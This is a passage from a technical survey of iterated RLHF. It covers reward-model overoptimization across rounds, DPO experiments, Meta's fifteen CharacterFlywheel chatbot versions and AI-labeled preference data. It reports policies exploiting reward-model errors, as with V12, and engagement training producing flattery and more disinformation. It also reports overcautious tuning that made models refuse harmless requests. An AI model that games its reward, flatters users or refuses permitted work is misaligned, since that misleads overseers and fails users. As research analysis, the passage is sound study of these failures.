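The derivation relies on two assumptions. One is that α and β stay constant from round to round, which requires each new reward model to be about as reliable in its own round as the first was in its round. Both vary with the amount of training data, so a developer who spread a fixed number of comparisons over more rounds might not meet this requirement. The formula is more realistic if every round brings a full new batch, but then the number of comparisons grows with the number of rounds.

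The other assumption is that distances add up. Gao and colleagues based this on their training runs, in which the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the number of steps. But training against different reward models could move the policy in different directions. If those directions were unrelated, the squared distances would add instead, and k moves of length d/k would leave the policy only d/√k from its starting point.

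Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail above some number of rounds because their curve can't be right for very short distances. As d approaches zero, the gain per unit of distance, α − β ln d, grows without limit, so the formula always predicts a higher total when the path is cut into more pieces. They also tried the curve d(α − β ln(1 + d)), which avoids this problem and would keep the total for any number of rounds below αd, but it predicted scores at larger distances less accurately.

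### Four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter annotator

Gao and colleagues left experiments with repeated rounds to others. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports four rounds, each with these steps:

1. The latest policy, which has 410 million parameters, writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold model with 7 billion parameters picks the better response in each pair.
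3. A new reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, trains on the comparisons for five passes.
4. A policy trains against that reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The researchers repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds and measured gold scores on 2,000 new instructions. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policies could move far from the starting model and overoptimize.

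They compared three ways of combining comparisons from different rounds. The table shows what the fourth reward model learns from in each case.

| Method | Comparisons used in round 4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 1,000 | All from round 4 |
| Equal samples | 1,000 | About 250 from each round |
| All joined | 4,000 | 1,000 from each round |

The training set grows with the number of rounds only when the data from each round are joined. But the gold model has made 4,000 judgments by the fourth round under every method, because the later responses come from policies produced in the earlier rounds. A paper that used only the latest data could therefore report its dataset size as either 1,000 or 4,000.

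Comparing the fourth round of "latest only" with the first shows the effect of newer responses for the same number of comparisons. Comparing "equal samples" with "latest only" shows whether mixing old and new data works better than using new data alone. Comparing "all joined" with "equal samples" shows the effect of four times as much data from the same mixture of rounds. The larger dataset also gives the reward model about 625 updates instead of 156, though the four-pass experiment at OpenAI suggests that extra updates alone do little.

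For these comparisons, every policy started from the same supervised model. All three methods did much better in the fourth round than in the first, especially when the policy had moved far from it. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, first-round policies collapsed and their gold scores fell below zero, while fourth-round scores stayed above zero. Joining all the data worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Equal samples did slightly better than the latest data alone. This ranking had appeared by the second round.

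So newer responses helped even without a larger training set, as in Anthropic's equal-size experiment, and here the annotator's standard could not have changed. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers ran only four seeds for "latest only", the method that best isolates the effect of newness. Old comparisons also helped when added to the latest 1,000.

The researchers did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses. That control would have shown how much of the joined method's advantage over the first round could come from a larger dataset without new rounds.

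The size of the benefit also depends on how far a policy moves in practice. *RLHF Workflow* notes that Anthropic's policies made responses, on average, more than e²⁵ times as probable as the starting model did, which suggests a KL divergence of around 25. The collapse occurs at KL divergences above 200, which is far higher, although KL divergences from different models and tasks are only roughly comparable.

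### Combining reward models instead of data

A developer can also keep the earlier reward models rather than retrain on their data. The researchers tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, averaging their parameters, and using the lowest score any of them gave. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters gave no clear advantage over the newest reward model alone.

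With a reward model of 160 million parameters, results improved for all the methods, most of all for the two that used the average or the lowest score. By the fourth round, these two did nearly as well as joining the data. The number of rounds therefore means little without the size of the reward model, and older comparisons can influence a policy even if the latest reward model never trained on them.

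### Where each round starts

Anthropic and Meta restarted every policy from the same model. The alternative is to continue from the last round's policy, which saves computation but keeps any bad habits. The researchers compared both, along with a compromise that mixes the parameters from the start and end of the previous round:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous end.

Setting η to 1 continues from the last policy, and setting it to 0 keeps the old start.

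Restarting was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the last round overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The researchers attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied after prolonged training. The compromise improved steadily, but it did not match restarting or repair the runs that had overoptimized most severely.

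The same number of rounds can involve different amounts of reinforcement learning. A policy from round 4 has gone through it only once if training restarts each round, but four times if training continues from the last policy, and in that case its distance from the original model has built up. In these experiments, the best policies and some of the worst came from four rounds.

### The plateau and the overoptimization that remains

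For most methods, gains shrank noticeably after the third round. The reward model's average scores moved closer to the gold scores in each round, fastest with joined data and slowest with only the latest data. Every method still showed slight overoptimization after four rounds.

Average scores also showed only part of the problem. Training pushes a policy toward the highest scores, where errors matter most, so the researchers put both sets of scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved farther from its starting point, and they diverged fastest in the first round.

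More rounds might not remove what is left. Ideally, the process would reach a stable reward model, one that would stay the same if the developer trained a policy against it, collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model. A theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a point if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses. The researchers point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy. The plateau could therefore be a limit of this setup rather than a sign that the reward model has stabilized.

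### How far the results support the formula

The results agree with the formula, in which the benefit equals βd ln k. Later rounds added less than earlier ones, and the benefit was greatest for policies that had moved far.

But this is only an indirect test, because the formula describes one path divided into shorter segments, while the researchers gave every round the full 6,000 steps. In the most successful runs, each policy also started over, so no path accumulated. A simpler explanation fits those runs equally well. If α stays the same and better data lower β from β₁ to β₄, the fourth-round policy gains (β₁ − β₄) d ln d more than the first-round policy over the same distance. This advantage also grows with distance when d is above 1, but the explanation contradicts the assumption that β stays constant.

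The diminishing returns don't separate the effect of rounds from the effect of comparisons either. When each round's data is added to the earlier data, the number of comparisons goes from 1,000 to 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. Its logarithm rises by 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29, as does the logarithm of the number of rounds. If batches are equal in size and the developer keeps all the data, a logarithmic law for rounds and one for comparisons predict curves of the same shape.

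The runs that continued from the last policy resemble the formula's single path more closely, and they failed. Their failure doesn't refute the formula, because each round was so long. The single-round curve falls below zero when ln d exceeds α/β, and under the formula, repeating a round that loses reward would lose more. A fairer test would continue from the last policy but stop each round early, and compare one, two and four rounds at the same total distance.

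### The same number of comparisons in one round or three

Many open-model developers run the loop with DPO. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* tests one round against three with the same total number of comparisons, a control that the four-round study lacks.

The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and a 13-billion-parameter gold model. For ordinary DPO, the researchers used about 77,000 comparisons of responses from a single initial model. For the iterative version, they started with 25,000 of these and collected the other 52,000 during training, comparing responses from the current policy with responses from the starting policy.

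Two other methods tested used no further gold labels. In both, a reward model trained on the original comparisons labeled new responses for DPO, either once or in several steps as the policy improved. The last column shows results on prompts from a different dataset.

| Training method | Gold reward | Gold reward, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all comparisons from the initial model | 2.15 | 1.71 |
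| DPO on new responses, learned labels, one step | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| DPO on new responses, learned labels, several steps | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| DPO, three rounds with new gold labels | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Three rounds beat one with the same number of gold labels, so the total number of labels is again an incomplete measure. With GPT-4 as judge on 100 prompts, the three-round policy won 42 comparisons against ordinary DPO, lost 13 and tied the rest. Each round also gave a higher gold reward than the one before at the same KL divergence.

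Even without new gold labels, training in several steps on learned labels achieved a surprisingly large share of the improvement, 0.44 of 0.52 points, or about 85%. Much of the benefit of repeated rounds may therefore come from training on the policy's own recent responses, even if the labels add no new information about the annotator's preferences. However, GPT-4's judgments showed a larger difference between the two methods, since the policy trained on learned labels won 37 times and lost 24 against ordinary DPO.

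Response length complicates these results because many reward models favor longer answers. The average response grew from 161 tokens after the first round to 243 after the second and 263 after the third. Ordinary DPO's responses averaged 241 tokens, so length probably explains more of the improvement between rounds than of the final advantage over ordinary DPO.

A larger run with a 7-billion-parameter model shows the same problem. After three rounds, a GPT-4 model preferred the policy's answers to its own 30.5% of the time, but only 24.2% after correcting for length. The corrected figure rose in every round, so longer answers don't fully explain the improvement.

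### Changing the annotator but not the count

*RLHF Workflow* describes a similar recipe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote several responses to each of 20,000 prompts. A fixed reward model, trained on public preference datasets, picked the best and worst responses to form one comparison per prompt. The researchers then ran DPO on all the comparisons collected so far.

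On the length-corrected test, the model scored 10.2% before preference training and 31.3% after three rounds, while a version trained with ordinary DPO scored 22.5%. The researchers also tried two other ways of scoring the responses, with the same prompts and three rounds.

| Reward used to pick responses | Length-corrected win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 31.3% | 656 |
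| Standard reward model with a penalty for length | 38.1% | 382 |
| The 13-billion-parameter gold model from the 2023 experiment | 20.7% | 745 |

The win rates vary by 17 percentage points, about twice the 9-point difference between ordinary DPO and three rounds. On a harder set of chat prompts, however, the length penalty lowered the win rate from 29.1% to 22.1%. The number of rounds and the number of comparisons don't measure these differences in the labels.

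In this recipe, each round continued training the policy from the previous one, which halved the training time without any visible loss. This seems to conflict with the collapse in the four-round study. One likely reason for the difference is that DPO still measured the policy against the original supervised model in every round. The four-round study used a far weaker KL penalty, which kept a continuing policy close to where it started the current round rather than to the original model. Continuing may be safe if something keeps the policy close to the original model.

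*RLHF Workflow* also includes a theorem about the number of rounds and the number of comparisons per round. It assumes that true reward is a weighted sum of q features of a response, and that the developer always collects comparisons where the current estimate is most uncertain. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about q rounds with q/ε² comparisons each are then enough to find a policy within ε of the best one. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many comparisons per round but no more rounds, because the number of rounds depends on how complicated the preferences are. In practice, developers can't measure uncertainty well enough to follow this procedure, and comparing the best and worst responses is only a rough substitute.

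### When more rounds could do harm

In all these experiments, new comparisons could correct the reward model's mistakes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining can also reinforce them. A policy in training produces responses that the current reward model overrates. These responses then make up much of the next training set, so the policy influences what the reward model learns. Standard methods treat the reward model as fixed and so don't account for this influence.

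The researchers first simulated the loop with a simple policy and a small neural network as the reward model. They retrained the reward model 4,000 times on a sliding set of 50 examples. The policy moved toward the true optimum at first, then drifted away. Drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and using a larger one helped considerably. The four-round study also got better results with larger reward models.

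Gauthier and colleagues propose lowering the reward for responses that the reward model currently overrates. They tested this correction on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 iterations, with another language model as the annotator. Excluding ties, the corrected policy's answers beat the standard policy's 63% of the time when the correction was calculated with access to the annotator, and 55% of the time when the reward model's errors were estimated from changes in its scores. They did not vary the number of rounds or include a reward model that was never retrained, so the language-model experiment can't show when further rounds become harmful.

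### How small a round can be

Some recent methods retrain so often that the number of rounds no longer means what it usually does. In the version of online RLHF that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes, each iteration adds one comparison and refits the reward model to all the data so far, so the number of rounds equals the number of comparisons. The Google DeepMind experiment that updates after every 64 comparisons would reach about 312 rounds by 20,000 comparisons.

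*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every training step, using the policy's own responses rather than new human judgments. A long training run would have thousands of rounds if every update counted as one, but none if a round required new human comparisons.

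## Meta's social chatbot through fifteen versions

Outside a simulation, new rounds bring new users and features, and sometimes new goals, along with new comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al.) is the fullest recent public record of this. It describes 15 versions of a Meta chatbot that came out between March 2024 and March 2025. The chatbot plays characters that people create in Meta's AI Studio and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters available at the US launch in July 2024 included a guide to local dining customs and a dog that gives affirmations (Meta, 2024). Meta developed seven versions before the launch and eight after it.

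### One cycle

Each version came out of a cycle with roughly these steps:

1. Sample conversations from internal testers and, after the launch, from real users, with filters for safety and privacy.
2. Have annotators compare responses, mainly by how engaging they are. The annotators also mark responses that break a character's instructions, and edit some of them.
3. Add the new comparisons to the earlier ones and train new reward models.
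4. Generate several responses to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one, provided it passes a set threshold.
5. Train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to imitate the selected responses and other examples, then apply DPO, then reinforcement learning against a reward model.
6. Test the result offline, then give it to randomly chosen users for a week and compare their behavior with that of users who have the current model.

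The DPO step uses a small, separate set of comparisons about safety, image generation and general ability, which Meta treats as a patch for urgent problems. The engagement comparisons influence the policy through the reward models instead. A single total for both sets would combine comparisons that train the policy on different things and in different ways.

Every version seems to start again from Llama 3.1, much as each version of Llama 2-Chat started from its base model. Some of the models that write responses in step 4 have 405 billion parameters, so the policy also learns by imitating larger models.

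Meta measures success by two kinds of engagement. Breadth is roughly the average share of days on which a user chats. Depth is the average amount of chatting, such as the number of messages sent, among users who chat. The table shows how each version after the launch changed breadth and depth. It also shows how often each of two reward models scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's. One reward model was trained on internal conversations and the other on users' conversations.

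| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user reward model | Win rate, internal reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Aug. 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | Sept. 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | Sept. 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | Oct. 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | Nov. 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | Jan. 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
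| V14 | Feb. 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | Mar. 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The gains vary widely between versions. Five of the eight changes in breadth and five of the eight in depth are clearly positive, given their margins of error. If all the changes in depth lasted and compounded, depth would have grown by about 74%, with V11, V13 and V14 accounting for roughly four fifths of that growth. Counting rounds misses these differences because it gives V9 the same weight as V13.

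### Engagement as the goal

Later versions had more preference training, but the comparisons mostly recorded which response was more engaging. An engaging response can be helpful and honest, but it can also flatter the user or make things up, so the extra training doesn't mean the later versions were better aligned.

A separate, controlled Meta experiment shows the tension. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models that differed only in the weight given to a reward model that predicts whether a user will leave a heart on a response. With weights of 0.1 and 0.3, hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% compared with a weight of zero. Scores from a helpfulness reward model fell, more so at the higher weight, and safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights. Because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation,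 too much of this training taught the model to write lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Nie and colleagues found the same problem with thumbs-up ratings, which users tend to give at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They therefore used models of user reactions only to help rank candidate responses, not as a direct target for reinforcement learning. The losses Han and colleagues measured are a warning about engagement training in general, but they don't show how much safety or helpfulness the AI Studio chatbot lost, if any.

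Engagement training also does not always push models in the same direction. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to write social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. The trained Qwen model beat its original version 57.5% of the time, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The trained Llama model beat its original version 52.4% of the time, but its share of posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Posts encouraging unsafe behavior became more common in both.

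### Four reward models and four batches

Nie and colleagues tested reward models from four dates on comparisons from the same four dates. Each reward model was trained on all the data up to its date. In the table, the first number in each cell is the accuracy on static comparisons, which appear to use conversations fixed in advance. The second is the accuracy on interactive comparisons, in which annotators chat with the models and choose a response at every turn. Random guessing would give 50%.

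| Latest training data | Tested on Sept. 23 batch | Oct. 18 batch | Nov. 18 batch | Dec. 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 23 | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| Oct. 18 | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| Nov. 18 | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| Dec. 29 | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

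Each row tests one reward model on different batches, so differences within a row measure the shift between batches. The September model was right on 72.5% of static comparisons from its own batch but only 57.2% of those from October, less than a month later. It did little or no better than chance on interactive comparisons from later batches. Noisy labels can't explain this, because the December model scored between 63% and 67% on the same comparisons.

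Within each column, the test stays the same and the training data grows. Adding three more batches raised accuracy on the September batch by only 1.7 percentage points for static comparisons and 3.6 for interactive ones, but adding the October batch raised accuracy on October's static comparisons by 14.9 points.

Nie and colleagues suggest that later data barely helped on old batches because each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. But a gain of 1.7 points would not be surprising even if the batches did not differ, because the September model had already learned from September's comparisons and, under Anthropic's formula, each doubling of the data adds only about 1 percentage point. The poor results on later batches are much stronger evidence that the batches differ.

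More of the old data would probably not have fixed those results. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly will, with unlimited data, learn the best approximation for the responses it was trained on. That approximation is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses.

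In AI Studio, however, the prompts and judgments could have changed as well as the responses. Meta tried to keep its annotation guidelines consistent, but users' interests, the characters and the mix of annotators could all have shifted. A loss of 15 points in a month is surprisingly large, and the reward models may also have learned cues specific to a batch, such as the style of whichever model won most often that month. These explanations can't be separated using the table alone; that would take a test in which, for instance, the same annotators compared old and new responses to the same prompts.

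Pooling the results would hide most of this. On static test data from all the batches, accuracy rose from 65.2% for the September model to 74.6% for the December one. Most of that improvement came from batches that the earlier models had not been trained on, although the pooled figures look like a steady gain from a larger dataset.

### Three labels instead of one

A smaller experiment shows that the number of judgments can mean little. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each response pair in a set, then trained reward models on three versions of the labels. They tested each model on pairs where all three annotators agreed and on pairs with one label picked at random.

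| Labels used for training | Accuracy, unanimous test pairs | Accuracy, one random label |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 60.2% |
| All three labels per pair | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 59.0% |

Using all three labels tripled the number of judgments but did not improve accuracy. Dropping the pairs on which annotators disagreed shrank the dataset without reducing accuracy. These results come from reward models that score one response at a time, but models that compare two responses directly gave similar results on the unanimous pairs. New judgments of the same pairs apparently add much less than judgments of new pairs.

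Anyone who used only the single-label test might have concluded that the training had almost no effect, because random disagreement between annotators hid a gain of about 4 points.

### Refusals and instructions by version

The next table shows how often the model refused harmless requests in internal and user conversations, and how often it broke its character's instructions.

| Version | False refusals, internal | False refusals, users | Instruction violations |
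|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 19.6% | – | – |
| V2 | 20.4% | – | 26.6% |
| V3 | 18.9% | – | 22.6% |
| V4 | 17.0% | – | 17.9% |
| V5 | 29.0% | – | 22.2% |
| V6 | 23.6% | – | 13.7% |
| V7 | 22.0% | – | 7.5% |
| V8 | 21.5% | – | 5.8% |
| V9 | 19.8% | 48.8% | – |
| V10 | 16.8% | 30.7% | – |
| V11 | 17.7% | 28.5% | – |
| V12 | 15.5% | 26.5% | – |
| V13 | 19.1% | 19.3% | – |
| V14 | 13.0% | 14.9% | – |
| V15 | 14.6% | 20.4% | – |

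False refusals in internal conversations peaked at V5 and V6 and did not return to V4's level until V10. Nie and colleagues attribute the peak to overcautious safety tuning. Because false refusals rose from V4 to V5 but had fallen by V15, the apparent effect of more preference training on refusals depends on which versions a study compares.

The fall in false refusals after V5 may not reflect better safety judgment. A model that complied with every request would have no false refusals, and Nie and colleagues don't report a rate of harmful compliance in their results by version. Which requests count as harmless also depends on the company's rules. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* describes an internal Meta document, reviewed by Reuters, that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.

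Instruction violations fell from 26.6% at V2 to 5.8% at V8, according to a language model that judged chats with mildly adversarial internal users and experts. Annotators had marked violations and edited responses to remove them, so this improvement probably came largely from training directly on the problem. Refusing to discuss an appropriate topic counts as a violation, so the measure overlaps with false refusals, which may be why both rose at V5.

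Nie and colleagues also report a smaller fall in violations on a broader test, from about 27% to 16%, but this is probably a mistake. The relative drop they give, 39.9%, exactly matches the fall in the share of responses containing emojis in their appendix, from 27.8% to 16.7%. Several other percentages in their discussion also match the wrong row. For example, the 78.2% change they report for the model's cooperativeness is the fall in instruction violations from 26.6% to 5.8%. The tables here use the appendix figures, which put the peak in false refusals at 29% rather than above 30%.

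### Version 12

V12 was the clearest failure. The reward model trained on users' conversations scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version, but depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The reward model trained on internal conversations scored V12's responses higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to exploit one reward model's mistakes, which is overoptimization.

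Collecting new comparisons did not prevent the problem with V12. The four batch dates in the reward-model table each fall exactly one week before the release of a version, from V10 to V13, so the November reward model was probably the one used for V12. Its accuracy on its own batch did not reveal the problem either. It was right on 72.5% of static comparisons and 62.8% of interactive ones, close to the October model's 72.1% and 64.4%. If the dates match this way, the October model was used for V11, which raised depth by 18.2%.

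Meta now aims to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Little evidence supports this limit. It rests on one failure, and V11 and V14 raised both measures of engagement despite exceeding 65% on user conversations. The disagreement between the two reward models distinguishes V12 from the other versions more clearly. Their win rates differed by 27 percentage points for V12 and by at most 11 for any other version.

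### What else changed between versions

Some of the gains had little to do with comparisons of text. V9 let users ask the chatbot for pictures. In a test against a text-only model, this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, the same as V9's total gain in breadth. In V10, the chatbot began creating pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of that version's engagement gains.

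Meta also changed the training algorithm. It first used online DPO, which applies DPO to responses that the policy generates during training. It later switched to a form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares the scores of all the responses to a prompt instead of learning from pairs. With the same starting model and data, GRPO raised breadth by 1.5% over online DPO, which is more than V8, V12 or V15 achieved as complete versions.

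After V12, Meta changed its annotation guidelines and the mix of data for the next three versions. Nie and colleagues say this was meant to reduce V12's heavy use of emojis, although in their appendix only 16.7% of V12's responses contain one, compared with 27.8% of V1's. Meta also collected extra comparisons to correct a reward model that favored English answers to Hindi prompts. The share of responses to Hindi users that were in the right language rose from 62% in V13 to 83% in V14.

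The base model may have changed as well. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, after the first seven versions, so those versions must have used an unreleased copy or an older model. Between V2 and V3, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 72.3% to 80.3%. Training on chat preferences seems unlikely to add that much knowledge.

A behavior can become more common even when the reward model doesn't score it. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, so the policy earned no reward for using them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute the increase to the earlier turns in the prompts, whose style the policy tends to copy. Counting comparisons or rounds would not reveal such a change.

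### Recent and earlier prompts

Each prompt in reinforcement learning is an unfinished conversation, and the policy writes only the next response. The chatbot's earlier turns come from the version in use at the time, so prompts from an old version's conversations put the new policy in situations that its own responses might not lead to.

Meta measured the effect of recent prompts by training two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from users' conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test that randomly assigned users to one of the two, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

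This is better evidence for the value of recent data than the progress from V8 to V15, because the two models came from the same starting point. The difference in depth is also more than twice the median gain of a complete version, about 4.4%. But the prompts may have differed in more than the model that produced them, since recent conversations could also involve newer characters, different topics or features that earlier versions lacked.

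The test also concerns the age of the prompts, not that of the comparisons. It suggests that a developer could improve a policy considerably by updating the prompts, without collecting new comparisons.

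## Skywork-Reward-V2 and the counting of AI-labeled comparisons

People made most of the judgments behind Anthropic's 2022 models and Meta's chatbots, but language models now make many of them because they are far cheaper. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human comparison costs about $1 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. A developer could buy a million AI comparisons for the price of 10,000 human ones, so one dataset may be larger than another only because its labels were cheaper.

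In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) tested what happens when AI labeling expands a dataset to tens of millions of comparisons. They gathered about 40 million existing pairs, checked them using both people and language models, and trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

### How 40 million pairs became 26 million

The pairs came from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. They already had labels, so the main job was to find out which labels to trust.

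The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight iterations, each with roughly these steps:

1. People label some pairs under a detailed protocol. Liu and colleagues call these labels "gold".
2. A reward model trains on AI-labeled pairs, called "silver", and takes a test on the gold ones.
3. For each gold pair, a search finds similar unchecked pairs. It finds eight if the reward model chose the wrong response, and fewer the more confident the model was in the right one.
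4. Several language models judge the new pairs, with similar gold examples in their instructions, and their votes decide the label.

The second stage covered the remaining pairs and used no human labeling. If the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage matched a pair's original label, the pair kept that label. Otherwise, language models chose the label. Liu and colleagues also checked pairs with a separate reward model trained only on gold labels. About 5 million pairs passed that check without any new labeling.

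The project therefore offers several possible dataset sizes.

| What is counted | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Collected from public sources | about 40 million |
| Kept after both stages | 26 million |
| Accumulated in the first stage | about 1 million |
| Verified by a person | under 500,000 |

The last figure may be much too high. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 human annotations a week for roughly nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That would be less than 0.5% of the 26 million pairs.

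### More data with and without curation

Liu and colleagues used an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, to test the effect of data volume. For each iteration, they trained reward models on all the pairs accumulated so far and averaged their scores on several benchmarks. In "flipped" pairs, the chosen and rejected responses are swapped because the curation process judged the original label to be wrong.

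| Data up to | Original labels | AI filtering only | Human-guided filtering | Human-guided filtering plus flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Iteration 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Iteration 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Iteration 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Eight iterations of added data with the original labels raised the score by only 2.2 points. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not make the reward model better than the initial one. Human-guided filtering raised the score by 8 points over the eight iterations, although it always left fewer pairs than the unfiltered data.

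Flipping the labels of rejected pairs added 4 points by the eighth iteration with human guidance, but only 0.3 without it. Flipping can only help if most of the rejected labels are wrong. When people checked a sample from the second stage, they agreed with 92% of the flips made by the two Skywork reward models together, but with only about 60% when two older reward models did the filtering.

The rise from one iteration to the next reflects more than volume, because each iteration also targeted the reward model's current mistakes, and the team replaced its weaker AI judges with newer ones late in the project. Today's models are more capable still, so AI filtering alone might now do better than this table shows.

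A smaller experiment within the first iteration compared the kinds of curation directly. Filtering by language models without human examples raised the score by 0.1 points, and human filtering raised it by 2.3. Human labels were more valuable when annotators had AI help. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the initial score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 under the full protocol, which allowed search engines and language models.

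Combining public datasets did not replace this work. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each popular dataset and another on all of them combined. The combination scored 68.9, compared with 69.4 for the best single dataset and 68.2 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, which has roughly 40,000 human-annotated samples. The 0.5-point loss may be due to chance, since three similar subsets in another of their experiments gave scores up to 0.6 points apart, but the much larger dataset brought no visible gain. This may be because the datasets reflect conflicting standards for what makes a response better. In early experiments that the team did not pursue, reward models trained on conflicting preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

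After about 290,000 of the 16 million pairs in the final training run, the reward model outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reaching that point took more than 290,000 pairs' worth of effort, because those pairs had already been through a process that used all the gold labels.

Most of these benchmarks use labels from AI or automatic checks, so they might favor AI-labeled training data. Two other tests suggest the improvement was real. On a private set of human judgments, the best of the three Skywork models tested agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. A Llama policy trained against that reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, while one trained against the company's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model averaged 34.4.

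### Independent and shared errors

Lambert describes AI preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". An AI judge gives much the same answer each time, but when it is wrong about one pair, it is likely to be wrong about similar pairs.

Suppose, for example, that there are ten kinds of comparison, and people's true preference is the same within each kind. One group of annotators labels 70% of pairs correctly, with random errors. An AI judge also labels 70% correctly, but it is always right on seven kinds and always wrong on the other three. The reward model learns whichever answer is more common for each kind. The last two columns show the expected share of kinds it learns correctly.

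| Labels per kind | Total labels | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70% | 70% |
| 11 | 110 | 92% | 70% |
| 101 | 1,010 | over 99.99% | 70% |
| 100,001 | about 1 million | practically 100% | 70% |

Random errors cancel as labels accumulate. With 101 independent labels, the chance that most are wrong is about 1 in 77,000. The AI judge's errors never cancel, so 110 labels with independent errors are more useful than a million from the judge, even though both sources are equally accurate on any single pair. In the simulations by Aouad and colleagues, the square-root-log law still fitted well with noisy labels, but the noise was random, unlike the judge's errors.

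Real annotators fall between these extremes. People share biases as well, such as a liking for flattery, and different AI judges make partly different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap by asking nine models from seven families to classify the relation between pairs of sentences. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

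k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On a test in which the models chose between two responses, the nine judges were worth about 2.0 votes. The corresponding figures for human annotators on the sentence tasks ranged from 4.0 to 5.8, so people's errors overlapped too, but less.

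Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found similar limits with a larger panel of models. They compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of many human answers to the same questions. On three tasks, 32 models matched the human spread about as closely as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would. These results concern repeated judgments of one item, so they don't show how many AI labels equal one human label in training data, where most pairs get a single label. They suggest that asking several models, as Skywork did, removes only part of the error the models share.

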